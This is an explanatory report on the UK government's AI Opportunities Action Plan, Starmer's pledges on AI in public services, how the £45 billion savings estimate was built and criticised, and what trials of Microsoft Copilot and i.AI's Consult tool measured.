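# The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Starmer government's commitments on AI in public services

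## What the plan and the prime minister promised

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a report of 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) that Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote for the UK government. The government published it on 13 January 2025 and promised the same day to take forward every recommendation. Many deal with data centres, research talent and regulation. Sixteen deal mainly with how government departments, councils and hospitals should find useful AI tools, try them out and spread the ones that work. Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister from July 2024 to July 2026, made further promises in a series of speeches.

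Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, commissioned the plan on 26 July 2024, three weeks after the general election, from Clifford, who then chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), Kyle asked for recommendations by September and announced an AI Opportunities Unit to help carry them out. The unit sat in his ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT led the programme until Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, split its work three ways, according to the Institute for Government.

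The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) set three goals. Britain should invest in the foundations of AI, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. It should push the use of AI across the public and private sectors. And it should have its own companies at the leading edge, so that it makes AI as well as buying it.

The government accepted nearly all of the plan's 50 recommendations, though ministers often said it had accepted every one. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) agrees with 47, including all sixteen on the public sector. It partially agrees with two, one on a licensed collection of British media for training AI and the other on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. On copyright and text mining, it notes only that a consultation was under way. When Kyle presented the plan to the UK Parliament in *Publication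 of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), he emphasised zones for data centres, public computing capacity, energy supply and support for British AI companies rather than public services.

### Clifford's argument

Clifford complained that good uses of AI in the public sector were often "at small scale and in silos". He pointed to police forces that used software to detect threats, and to a £21 million fund that was bringing AI analysis of chest X-rays and CT scans to more than half of England's acute hospital trusts. In a Department for Education pilot with teachers, a marking tool reached 92% accuracy on the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds when it could draw on suitably coded material. He also cited estimates that AI assistants free up to 20% of an employee's time and that AI drafting cuts the time to produce documents in professional services by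 20 to 80%. Because the first estimate is a maximum and the second is a very wide range, a department cannot use either to predict how much time a tool would save across its whole workforce.

Clifford's remedy began with the government investing in "becoming a great customer", because its purchases could improve services, shape the AI market and give young British firms a domestic buyer. He warned that this would take radical change in procurement. Improving services can also conflict with supporting British firms, since the best tool for a hospital may come from a large American supplier. Clifford wanted suppliers from Britain and abroad, with tenders that gave newcomers a fair chance.

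Clifford conceded that nobody can know what AI will look like in ten years, but he judged that most experts expected rapid progress to continue. If progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using existing systems and from a better-trained workforce. If it continued, others would make the important decisions for countries without a stake in AI. He therefore thought the risks of underinvesting "much greater" than those of investing too much. This argument supports preparing as a nation, and it is strongest for computing power and skills, which keep some of their value whatever happens. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular council should buy a particular tool, where a bad purchase harms the council's budget and the people it serves. Clifford had a procedure for those decisions.

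### Scan, Pilot, Scale

The procedure is to look for useful AI, test it quickly, then spread what works. Twelve recommendations set out what these steps require, and four more cover dealings between the public and private sectors. DSIT took responsibility for all sixteen.

Scanning means keeping track of what AI can do and matching it to the government's biggest problems. Clifford wanted an AI lead for each of Starmer's five "missions", which *A 'restless and relentless' government* (Markson, 2025) lists as economic growth, clean energy, safer streets, opportunity and the NHS. The leads would look for places where AI might help, starting from what users need, and a central team would follow the technology and the market for them. Officials would also form partnerships with AI vendors and startups to learn what products were coming and tell firms what the state would want. DSIT agreed to appoint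 the leads and build the team, and promised an update on both in autumn 2025. It also agreed to "explore" partnerships with vendors and to report by the summer.

A pilot, in Clifford's sense, is a quick prototype or a small purchase with few formalities, followed by a robust evaluation and published results. He made five recommendations here:

- **Sourcing.** Public bodies should use one framework to decide whether to build a tool, buy it or run a competition. DSIT promised the framework by summer 2025.
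- **Prototyping.** A central team of engineers and designers should build and test early versions for important projects. DSIT promised to have one when it launched its new "digital centre", which it did eight days later.
- **Hiring.** The civil service should create a senior technical career track, screen AI applicants for technical skill and set their pay at 75% or more of the private-sector rate. DSIT agreed to build on existing recruitment, but its reply contains no pay figure.
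- **Room to experiment.** Teams need easy access to data, language models and computing power. DSIT said it would extend what the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team that builds AI tools, already had.
- **Procurement.** Small sums for pilots should come quickly, with heavier checks only as the spending grows, and startups should receive payment for each round of a competition they get through. DSIT undertook to "scope and understand options".

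Clifford thought AI had to be used at scale to make any real difference to productivity. He asked for a central service, with its own funding and senior backing, to expand a select number of proven pilots to national use. He wanted national tenders for each mission, modelled on the NHS diagnostics fund, which had spread £21 million across twelve imaging networks and 66 hospital trusts. He also wanted a shared set of AI models and software that could handle tens or hundreds of millions of interactions with citizens. He said government should require systems to work together and teams to reuse code, and should publish that code where possible.

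DSIT was most cautious on this step. It would "scope" the scaling service and the tenders, and for the shared software it would study other countries, including Singapore, and explore options. It turned Clifford's requirement on code into a commitment to reusable, open code "whenever appropriate", in line with an existing code of practice. An update on all four was due in autumn 2025.

In the remaining four recommendations, Clifford first called for contracts that oblige suppliers to keep reviewing and adopting newer technology. He also wanted government systems opened to outside software through standard connections, so that a company's tools could deal directly with a planning office, for example. He proposed an "AI Knowledge Hub", a single site for guidance, results and case studies, and DSIT promised to pilot it by summer 2025. Finally, he gave the digital centre three months to identify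 some quick wins. DSIT immediately named five for delivery by the summer: expand and open-source one or two tools then in pilot, expand an AI tool for citizens, run hackathons for the five missions, pilot the Knowledge Hub, and appoint the mission leads. The response mentions the leads twice, once with a summer date and once with an autumn update.

DSIT's "agree" covered commitments of varying strength. For twelve of the sixteen recommendations, the deadline it set was for an update, and on six it committed only to exploring or scoping. It attached no money to any of the sixteen because departments had yet to settle their budgets in the 2025 Spending Review. The AI Opportunities Unit would track progress and report to Kyle, so the department responsible for the commitments would also monitor them.

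### Starmer's speeches

Starmer launched the plan at University College London on the day it was published. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) made his firmest pledge, to increase public computing power twentyfold. He also brought Clifford into Downing Street. Clifford would advise ministers on carrying out his own recommendations, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*.

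In the speech, Starmer said AI could help teachers plan lessons, predict which patients would miss appointments, spot potholes, speed up planning applications and almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork. He gave no dates or targets for these uses. He adopted Clifford's view of risk, telling public servants that fear of a small danger too often made them miss a large opportunity. He also said that AI would make services "more human", because staff would have more time for people.

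In a speech two months later, *PM remarks on the fundamental reform of the British state*, Starmer (2025) promised to send AI teams into every government department, but he did not say how big the teams would be or when they would arrive. A government press release from the day before, *I will reshape the state to deliver security for working people* (UK government, 2025), contained more specific pledges to bring in 2,000 apprentices by 2030 through TechTrack, a scheme for digital jobs in public bodies, and to have one in ten civil servants in technology and digital roles within five years. An earlier government plan, for 2022 to 2025, had aimed for 6% of the civil service.

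The same press release contained the rule that people most often associate with the speech: "No person's substantive time should be spent on a task" that digital tools or AI can do better, more quickly and to the same standard. The published transcript of the speech does not include it. The rule is a demanding test for managers because somebody must first establish that a tool is both faster and at least as good, and Starmer did not say who would do that or how. He spoke of £45 billion in efficiency savings from digital reform, whereas his press office had used the wider phrase "savings and productivity benefits".

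Starmer did not expect departments to do this unprompted. In a podcast interview after the speech, he said Downing Street would have to supply the "oomph" (Markson, 2025, *'Departments won't move fast enough on tech'*).

In *Prime Minister's remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, delivered on 9 June, Starmer (2025) presented Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents, some of them handwritten, into digital records. Councils in Exeter, Westminster, and Nuneaton and Bedworth were trying it. Starmer said he wanted to roll it out, and the UK government's *PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* (2025) said all councils would have access by spring 2026. That date makes the pledge one of his easiest to check. He gave no such detail about his hopes that AI would speed up hospital discharges and help with the asylum backlog.

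In the same speech, Starmer set a target for the government and eleven companies to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030. The target covers the whole economy, so progress towards it is a poor measure of skills in the public sector. He also announced £1 billion for the computing expansion he had promised in January.

Starmer returned to the event in June 2026, the month before he left office. Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, said that 1.7 million workers had received the training, and added new commitments. The government would provide AI tutors to the 450,000 children on free school meals, though he gave no completion date. It would also launch an AI tool to help people who are out of work find jobs and write CVs, and buy about £400 million of specialist AI chips, a pledge aimed mainly at British startups.

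### GDS, i.AI and the Blueprint

Much of the work fell to teams that Starmer had inherited. The oldest was the Government Digital Service (GDS), which dates from 2011, according to UKAuthority's *Central Digital and Data Office goes into operation*. It runs the GOV.UK website and the common tools that other departments build into their services, for example to take payments or send messages. In April 2021 a new Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) took charge of strategy, standards and checks on delivery, and led the digital profession across government, while GDS kept responsibility for the products, according to Government Digital Service's *The next steps for digital, data and technology in government* (2021).

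i.AI was much younger and much smaller. The previous, Conservative government launched it in November 2023 with 30 staff, shared between the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. Dowden, in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*, said in February 2024 that this team had begun ten pilots in a few months, and announced that it would grow to 70. Oliver Dowden had also agreed with the Treasury that departments would get money for AI projects only if they worked with i.AI. Recruitment took time. By September 2024 the team had 43 people, according to Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence put its own strength at about 60 on a web page archived in July 2026, and said it had hired most of them from outside the civil service.

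All three bodies belonged to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, until July 2024. DSIT announced on 8 July that they would join it, and Starmer confirmed the transfer on 24 July in a written statement, Hansard's *Machinery of Government* (2024). He wanted DSIT to be the "digital centre of government", a single department that would both deliver digital services and have the means to encourage innovation in business.

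The Cabinet Office administers standards and controls that bind other departments, and GDS had used that authority to require changes and to step in when projects went wrong. Trendall asked whether GDS could still do so after moving to DSIT.

On 21 January 2025, eight days after Clifford's plan, Kyle published DSIT's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025). Under the blueprint, the government merged the Government Digital Service (GDS), CDDO, i.AI, the Geospatial Commission (which handled location data) and parts of a unit on responsible technology into one organisation. *Same name, new ambitions* (2025), published by GDS, explains that officials considered many names for the merged organisation but kept GDS because it already had a reputation at home and abroad.

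The enlarged GDS would set digital strategy for government and write a Government Digital and AI Roadmap by summer 2025. It would keep running GOV.UK and One Login, a single account for government services, and build a GOV.UK app. It would also build a National Data Library to help public bodies find and reuse each other's data. Its other duties were to set standards, measure digital performance, apply controls on digital spending and negotiate contracts for the whole public sector. A new team would redesign services that involve more than one department.

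The prototyping team, the market intelligence and the procurement framework with its national tenders came almost directly from Clifford's plan. Other GDS duties were new, including a service to test AI models and products before release and an outside panel to advise on responsible use. Within GDS, i.AI would build and test tools for customer service, casework, prevention and policy work, aiming for the £45 billion a year in possible gains. Other departments and public bodies would still deliver most AI projects themselves.

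DSIT set further deadlines for the rest of the public sector. By 2026, public bodies would need a digital leader on their executive committee and a digital specialist among their non-executive directors. By the end of 2027, services that issue a paper or card credential would have to offer a digital version as well, with a few exceptions such as some travel documents. Departments would publish annual figures on their performance, including AI adoption. DSIT later told MPs that central departments had collectively agreed to the Blueprint before it was published (*GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence*).

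The agreement came without a budget, and Kyle's officials described the measures as "ambitions" that depended on later funding decisions. They also played down the centre's authority, telling departments "We're not here to take the wheel". Departments would keep the great majority of digital staff. The Blueprint has no equivalent of Dowden's rule, which tied AI money to cooperation with i.AI. Seven weeks later, Starmer's remark about "oomph" implied a much harder push from the centre.

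The table lists the main public-sector pledges that an outsider could check.

| Pledge | Deadline | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| AI lead for each of the five missions | Summer 2025 | DSIT |
| Framework for building or buying AI | Summer 2025 | DSIT |
| Pilot of the AI Knowledge Hub | Summer 2025 | DSIT |
| One or two pilot tools expanded and open-sourced | Summer 2025 | DSIT |
| Government Digital and AI Roadmap | Summer 2025 | DSIT |
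| AI teams in every government department | None given | Starmer |
| Extract available to all councils | Spring 2026 | UK government |
| Digital leaders on executive committees and boards | 2026 | DSIT |
| Digital version of paper and card credentials | End of 2027 | DSIT |
| 2,000 TechTrack apprentices | 2030 | UK government |
| One in ten civil servants in digital roles | March 2030 | UK government |
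| AI tutors for 450,000 children | None given | Starmer |

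## How the £45 billion estimate was made

The £45 billion estimate comes from DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), published on the same day as the Blueprint. Kyle had asked for a rapid check on how well the public sector uses technology. His officials, with help from the consultancy Bain & Company, collected answers from more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. The review mostly describes old systems, paper forms and a shortage of technical staff. In a paragraph on falling productivity, it says that "full potential digitisation" of public services could bring over £45 billion a year in "unrealised savings and productivity benefits", or 4–7% of public sector spending.

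AI accounts for only part of the £45 billion. DSIT expected the gains to come mostly from simpler processes, AI that takes over manual work, online channels that cost less to run, and automated checks against fraud. The total includes both cashable savings, which lower what a public body spends, for instance because it employs fewer people or gives up a building, and gains that leave its budget unchanged. If a tool saves a social worker an hour a day and the council keeps the social worker, families may get more attention, but the wage bill stays the same.

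Ministers often talked about the whole sum as if it were cash. *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, a government press release issued two days before the review came out, called the sum "savings" in its headline and compared it with a year's funding for every primary school in the country. In the release, Kyle called it a "jackpot" twice the size of the "black hole" that Labour had found in the public finances. Starmer's phrase "efficiency savings" in March 2025 gave the same impression. The UK government used the word "jackpot" again in *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, about a trial of coding assistants, and also linked its trial of Microsoft's Copilot to the £45 billion. Neither trial could confirm a figure for the whole public sector, since each tested a single kind of tool.

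### From 350,000 roles to the whole public sector

DSIT published the total without any workings. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee of MPs that scrutinises the department, remarked on the lack of detail at a hearing in March 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Digital centre of government*, 2025). Baroness Maggie Jones, a minister, gave the House of Lords a breakdown on 1 April (DSIT, *Electronic Government*, 2025). On 10 April, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, gave a longer account in a letter to Onwurah, which Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes in some detail.

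Simplifying and automating tasks accounts for £36 billion, moving services online for £4 billion, and reducing fraud and error for £6 billion. The total is £46 billion, which is consistent with the estimate of "over £45 billion".

The £36 billion is based on an internal analysis by CDDO, the strategy office that became part of the enlarged GDS. Clark's letter described findings from central government, the NHS and the police, which officials then applied to the entire public sector. Maggie Jones described the starting point as an analysis of the Civil Service, with case studies added. Another DSIT minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that September in DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that officials had examined 350,000 public sector roles "using Civil Service data" and scaled up the result. The three descriptions do not quite match, because Clark's includes the NHS and the police, and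 nurses and police officers are not civil servants.

Broadly, officials estimated how much of each job consists of routine tasks, assumed that technology could do them, and counted the time saved as a gain. The news organisation POLITICO obtained some of the figures for routine work under freedom of information law. DSIT judged 62% of the work of an administrative assistant (the most junior civil service grade) to be routine, 48% of an executive officer's and none of a senior civil servant's, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*.

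DSIT also told Onwurah's committee that it assumed machines would take over all of the routine tasks and 10% of the rest, as quoted by the technology news site Fudzilla. For an administrative assistant, that would mean 62% of the job plus a tenth of the remaining 38%, or about 66% in total. An executive officer's work would shrink by about 53% and a senior civil servant's by 10%.

The assumption that every routine task would be automated is very strong. Staff may still have to check the output and deal with cases the software cannot handle, and a tool that saves five minutes at a time does not necessarily free a full hour that a manager can use for other work.

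The scaling is another weak point. The public sector has nearly 6 million employees, so the 350,000 roles cover about 6% of the workforce if each stands for one post. That sample is large enough, but it doesn't resemble the rest of the workforce. Many civil servants process applications and write documents, whereas much of the wider public sector teaches children, treats patients or looks after elderly people. We can learn little about a care worker's day from a model built on civil service grades. Maggie Jones did not say which case studies officials had used to adjust for this.

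She did not show how she calculated the £4 billion or the £6 billion either. The review does show where cheaper ways of dealing with the public might save money. The tax authority was handling about 100,000 phone calls a day, and the driver licensing agency about 45,000 letters.

### Checking the sums

In the letter, Clark also wrote that AI could reduce "current baseline spend" by 31%, and that the £36 billion was a conservative figure, with an upper bound of £72 billion a year.

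Computer Weekly does not say what the baseline covers. It cannot be all public spending, because 31% of that would be well over £300 billion. If the 31% reduction yields £36 billion, the baseline is about £116 billion (36 ÷ 0.31), which might be the pay bill of part of the public sector. If it yields £72 billion, the baseline is about £232 billion, close to the entire public sector wage bill, which was £240 billion in 2022–23 according to the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*. In that case, officials would have valued 31% of all public sector workers' paid time at £72 billion and then halved it to be cautious. Both readings are inferences from the arithmetic. Either way, the 31% seems to apply to staff costs or something of similar size, so it does not mean a cut of nearly a third in the cost of government.

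The 4–7% range is easier to explain. Clark gave an upper bound only for automation, so the table keeps the other two parts constant.

| Part of the estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying and automating tasks | £36bn | £72bn |
| Moving services online | £4bn | £4bn |
| Less fraud and error | £6bn | £6bn |
| Total | £46bn | £82bn |

If £46 billion is 4% of public spending and £82 billion is 7%, total spending is £1.15 trillion by the first calculation and £1.17 trillion by the second. These totals are nearly the same, and both are close to what the UK public sector was spending in a year. The doubling of the automation figure therefore accounts for the whole range, and the figure ministers quoted is at the bottom of it.

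The review puts the estimate at "over £45 billion", but in June 2025 Clark told MPs "up to £45 billion" (DSIT, *Digital Technology*, 2025), which turns the minimum into a maximum. She also described the £36 billion as conservative, which it is compared with £72 billion, but that description is hard to reconcile with the assumption about routine tasks.

Narayan made a different change in September, when he attributed the full £36 billion to "using AI". Clark and Maggie Jones had described this part of the estimate more broadly, as simplifying and automating work, some of which needs no AI. For example, a department can abolish a form, or connect two databases so that nobody has to type the same address twice.

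### Costs, dates and cash

The £45 billion is a gross figure, before subtracting the cost of achieving the gains. Maggie Jones said they would need "substantial, bespoke investment", and Clark wrote that officials still had to work with departments to find out what the projects would cost. The review estimates that the public sector spent about £26 billion on technology in 2023, around 30% less than comparable organisations. Matching them would cost about £11 billion more each year, a quarter of the expected gain, and might not pay for full digitisation.

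MPs were still asking about costs a year later. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, wrote to the head of the Cabinet Office to ask how the government had allowed for licences, training, maintenance and cyber security in its claims about AI and productivity (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). He also asked how time savings would turn into benefits.

The estimate has no date, so it is impossible to say in any given year whether the government is behind. Clark gave no "specific timeframe" in the letter and expected the benefits "over the long term".

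There is also no breakdown by department. When a member of the Lords asked for one, along with the split between cashable and other gains and the investment required, ministers declined. They replied on 14 May 2025, in DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025), that officials had designed the estimate "to highlight the value at stake" and not to guide particular organisations. They added that the government's own efficiency rules did not oblige them to publish more. The most specific statement on the cashable share is still Maggie Jones's from April, that it would be a "sizable proportion", which could mean £10 billion or £35 billion, and would vary by field and profession.

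The Treasury did not base its plans on the figure. A peer asked whether the 2025 Spring Statement or the accompanying forecast from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility had included the £45 billion. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, avoided answering yes or no in HM Treasury's *Electronic Government* (2025). He called the figure a long-term potential benefit and said the Office was responsible for judging the fiscal effects of policy.

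The June Spending Review, which set departmental budgets, did not include savings on this scale, though it was the obvious place for them. Asked why, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, again called the figure a long-term estimate. In HM Treasury's *Public Sector* (2025) he pointed to a different target, under which every department would find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. The UK government put the efficiencies it had agreed with departments at almost £14 billion a year by then. The IFS, a research institute that studies tax and public spending, said £9 billion of this was to come from the NHS. The government's plans therefore contained less than a third of the £45 billion, and that amount was not limited to digital efficiencies.

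### The missing methodology

Maggie Jones had promised that a more detailed methodology would appear online "in due course", and Clark had promised peer-reviewed findings, which GDS was working on with academics. Six weeks after the first promise, DSIT was referring peers back to the review for details. Government Transformation later reported that the department planned to release the model's code and an accessible version of its method, but had set no date. There is no sign that it released either.

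The nearest thing to the promised research is a paper by Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025). They used a language model to assess, task by task, how exposed civil service jobs are to AI, based on adverts for 193,497 vacancies over six years. One of them, Matthew Lyon, has a DSIT address and another, Oliver Hauser, is at the University of Exeter, so the paper fits Clark's description of officials working with academics, but it is unclear whether she meant this paper. Exposure means that AI could do or assist with a task, which does not show how much money it would save, and a study of civil service vacancies cannot justify extending the result to hospitals and schools.

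### What the critics said

Laura Gilbert, who set up i.AI, had seen the methodology and was less critical of it than most. At the March 2025 hearing she told MPs that it was "perfectly good" as a way to estimate possible savings, "but of course it is a guess". She thought some gains would come quickly, where a tool could save many people time without touching old systems. Much of the rest was a "long tail", in which a team might work for a year and a half to save 1% when it could have been doing something more useful. She did not expect anyone ever to announce that the £45 billion had been saved. She wanted ministers to choose 15 or 25 specific things to do, estimate the effect of each and make that the target. By then she was running a programme shared between the Ellison Institute of Technology and the Tony Blair Institute, and was still advising DSIT.

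At the same hearing, Richard Pope, the first product manager of GOV.UK, worried about how the figure would affect priorities. He said AI had become "synonymous with savings", although better design and ordinary software could also save money. He gave the example of a new planning system that had saved council officers a great deal of time and, as far as he knew, contained no AI. In his experience, projects that start from a savings target tend to produce services that do not work well for the public.

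The most damaging criticism came from Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, who told MPs in October 2025 that most government spending goes on salaries or infrastructure (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Digital centre of Government*, 2025). If the £45 billion meant cashable savings, he said, it would be very difficult to reach without "pretty meaningful headcount reductions" or cuts to capital spending. He thought it more achievable as an improvement in services for the same money. He found the efficiency plans that departments had published with the Spending Review much more reasonable. He put their total at £8 billion or £9 billion, lower than the official £14 billion, and complained that they were vague about how departments would reach it.

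Onwurah then asked Davies about the assumption that machines could do all routine tasks. He replied that he did not know what a routine task was, and was not sure the government did either. In the short term, he expected more from working wi-fi and laptops that start up quickly.

The government had in effect already answered some of this. Ministers presented the figure as an indication of long-term potential, and said that each project would need its own appraisal under the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether spending is worthwhile. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected a budget, but a weaker defence of how Kyle and Starmer used the number, because "jackpot" implies money that somebody can collect. Clark's letter was more careful than either of them in its conclusion, where the opportunity from AI became "multiple billions".

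In April 2025 Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, expressed concern about the lack of a timetable and the reliance on "extrapolations and assumptions". Fourteen months later, the committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and cited the £45 billion as a claim without proper support. The criticism is justified on the available evidence, because DSIT had had more than a year to publish its workings, but it does not show that the true figure is lower.

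### Other models

Gilbert also told MPs that several organisations had arrived at roughly the same number. This agreement gives the estimate limited support, because models that use the same approach tend to have the same errors.

The Tony Blair Institute's model closely resembles DSIT's. Its researchers took O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and used ChatGPT to judge what AI could do, treating ChatGPT as "a form of the wisdom of the crowd". They concluded that AI could save about a fifth of the public workforce's time. A fifth of the £240 billion wage bill is £48 billion, close to DSIT's total.

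The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* estimates savings, after costs, of £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next, but only if the government chooses to "bank" the time saved by shrinking the workforce. Dunton (2024) reports in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* that this would mean cutting about 1.15 million jobs. DSIT published no equivalent figure for the £45 billion.

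Such models also depend on what their makers include. Seven weeks before that paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024), written with the company Faculty AI, put potential savings at an average of £40 billion a year. It covered a broader change in how government works, so the two estimates do not strictly contradict each other.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, and the universities of Oxford and Bath based their estimate on transactions instead of jobs. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), they counted about 143 million complex transactions a year between citizens and central government, such as applications that an official has to decide, and judged 84% of them highly automatable. Saving an average of one minute on each transaction would free about 1,200 person-years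 of work. At £48,000 a post, which is the public sector wage bill divided by its 5 million full-time equivalents, that saving would be worth about £58 million a year. Saving ten minutes would be worth just under £600 million. These transactions are a small part of what the public sector does, so the result cannot confirm or refute the £36 billion. The method assumes the number of minutes a tool saves, but a trial can measure it.

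## What trials of the AI tools measured

At the end of September 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS) began a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. Twelve organisations took part, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government, and 20,000 of their staff received licences. The main result in GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) is that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The government called the methodology "robust" in a statement to MPs (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025).

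The 26 minutes came from a survey. Near the end of the trial, GDS asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts gave each answer the midpoint of its range, counted the top range as 60 minutes and took the average. Nobody timed any work, and GDS had no comparison group of similar staff without Copilot. Users whom Copilot slowed down could only choose "none or less than 5 minutes", so the time they lost was not subtracted from the average.

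About 36% of licence holders (7,115 people) answered the survey, and they probably used Copilot more than those who didn't. Only 2% of respondents had not used it at all, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders had not opened it in the previous 30 days. If that fifth saved no time and everyone else saved 26 minutes, the average across all licence holders would be about 21 minutes.

GDS told readers to treat self-reported time savings with care and acknowledged that it could not tell how people had spent that time. The survey is better evidence of what staff thought of Copilot. In it, 82% said they did not want to go back to working without the tool. Staff valued it most for drafting documents. Policy staff found it weak where sources disagreed or context mattered.

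### Two departments' own evaluations

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT), one of the twelve organisations, evaluated its own 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), DBT asked all of these users to keep a diary for one week in November. They recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

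The analysts then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user discarded Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This correction reduced the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Users still saved 1.3 hours drafting a document and 0.2 hours writing an email, but they saved no time on presentations and lost more than half an hour scheduling a meeting.

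Multiplying each corrected average by the number of times the task appears in the 300 usable diaries gives about 610 hours saved, or two hours a week per person. DBT users therefore believed they saved roughly 24 minutes a working day, very close to the GDS figure. But respondents recorded about five uses a week each, so the total is right only if each use saves nearly half an hour on average.

DBT also watched eleven people work, six with Copilot and five without, while a second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against more than 41 for the others, and produced better summaries. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. They made slides almost eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for colleagues without the tool, so the time saving is misleading on its own. DBT accepted that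 eleven people across four kinds of task were far too few to settle anything.

DBT "did not find robust evidence" that the time savings had improved productivity. Non-users it interviewed had noticed no improvement in colleagues with Copilot. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so these findings do not show that Copilot had no effect on productivity.

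The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs benefits and jobcentres, surveyed 1,716 head-office staff who had Microsoft 365 Copilot and 2,535 who did not. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared their answers about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. It used regression, a statistical method that adjusts for differences between groups, to estimate the effect of having a licence.

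DWP estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22. The unadjusted estimate was 10 minutes. Adjusting for interest in AI accounted for nearly all of the increase, while grade, age, job and health made hardly any difference. The researchers' explanation is that people who are keen on AI also tend to spend longer on the tasks studied, which hides part of Copilot's benefit. That may be right, but DWP asked people to recall their earlier interest in AI after months of using the tool. If using Copilot changed what they remembered, the adjustment could be wrong.

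DWP's 19 minutes is an average of eight separate estimates, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, so it is not a stricter version of GDS's 26-minute figure. Added together, the eight estimates imply a saving of more than two and a half hours a day for someone who does all eight tasks, yet only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour. When DWP asked users directly for their total saving, their answers averaged about 37 minutes by GDS's midpoint method.

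| Trial | Evidence | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDS, twelve organisations | 7,115 survey answers | None | 26 minutes a day |
| DBT | 300 diaries, 11 people observed | Five people, for observed tasks only | From 1.3 hours saved per draft to 0.6 hours lost on scheduling |
| DWP | Survey of 1,716 users | 2,535 non-users, not assigned at random | 19 minutes, averaged over eight tasks; 10 before adjustment |

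The results differ mainly because the departments measured time savings differently. GDS asked each user for the total time saved, DBT measured savings task by task and subtracted time spent on extra work, and DWP compared two groups. All three based their main figures on people's own estimates, and none assigned licences wholly at random. A trial that assigned them at random and counted finished work of an acceptable standard would be much more convincing.

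### What 26 minutes is worth

If the figure of 26 minutes saved a day is correct, it adds up to about 95 hours over a working year of about 220 days. That is 13 working days of 7.4 hours, or roughly 6% of a person's time. At £48,000 a post, the public sector average, the time is worth about £2,800 a year.

The time saved becomes a cashable saving only if a manager reduces the number of paid posts. Seventeen people who each save 6% of their time free up the equivalent of one job. When one of them leaves, the manager could keep the post empty if the other sixteen can do that person's work in the time they save. That is plausible in a team where everybody processes the same kind of form, but much harder if the person who leaves is the only lawyer. The cost of seventeen licences, training and checking then reduces the saving.

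Queues get shorter only if time is saved at the stage that causes the delay. If a benefit claim is waiting for a doctor's letter, faster email writing in head office will not speed it up. DWP's trial excluded jobcentre staff, so it could provide little evidence about waiting times for the public.

In DWP's survey, 89% of users said they put the time they saved into other work. That work may well have been useful, but nobody measured what it produced. Some DBT staff used the time for strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. A break may improve an official's work, but a department can't budget for it as a saving. The Productivity Institute's *An old challenge in the new era* recommends using benchmarks and funding to keep public bodies under steady financial pressure to become more efficient. Without such pressure, managers have little reason to turn the time saved into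 financial savings.

### How i.AI tested Consult

i.AI's own tools do narrower jobs than Copilot, which makes them easier to test. Several belong to a set called Humphrey, after the senior official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The one with the best published evidence is Consult, which sorts the public's answers to government consultations. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample, draw up a list of themes, and then go through every response to record which themes it contains.

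Consult does much of this with language models. According to DSIT's transparency record, the tool first classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then generates topics, merges those that overlap and rewords them neutrally. Officials edit and approve the resulting list of themes. Consult then labels every response with themes from that list.

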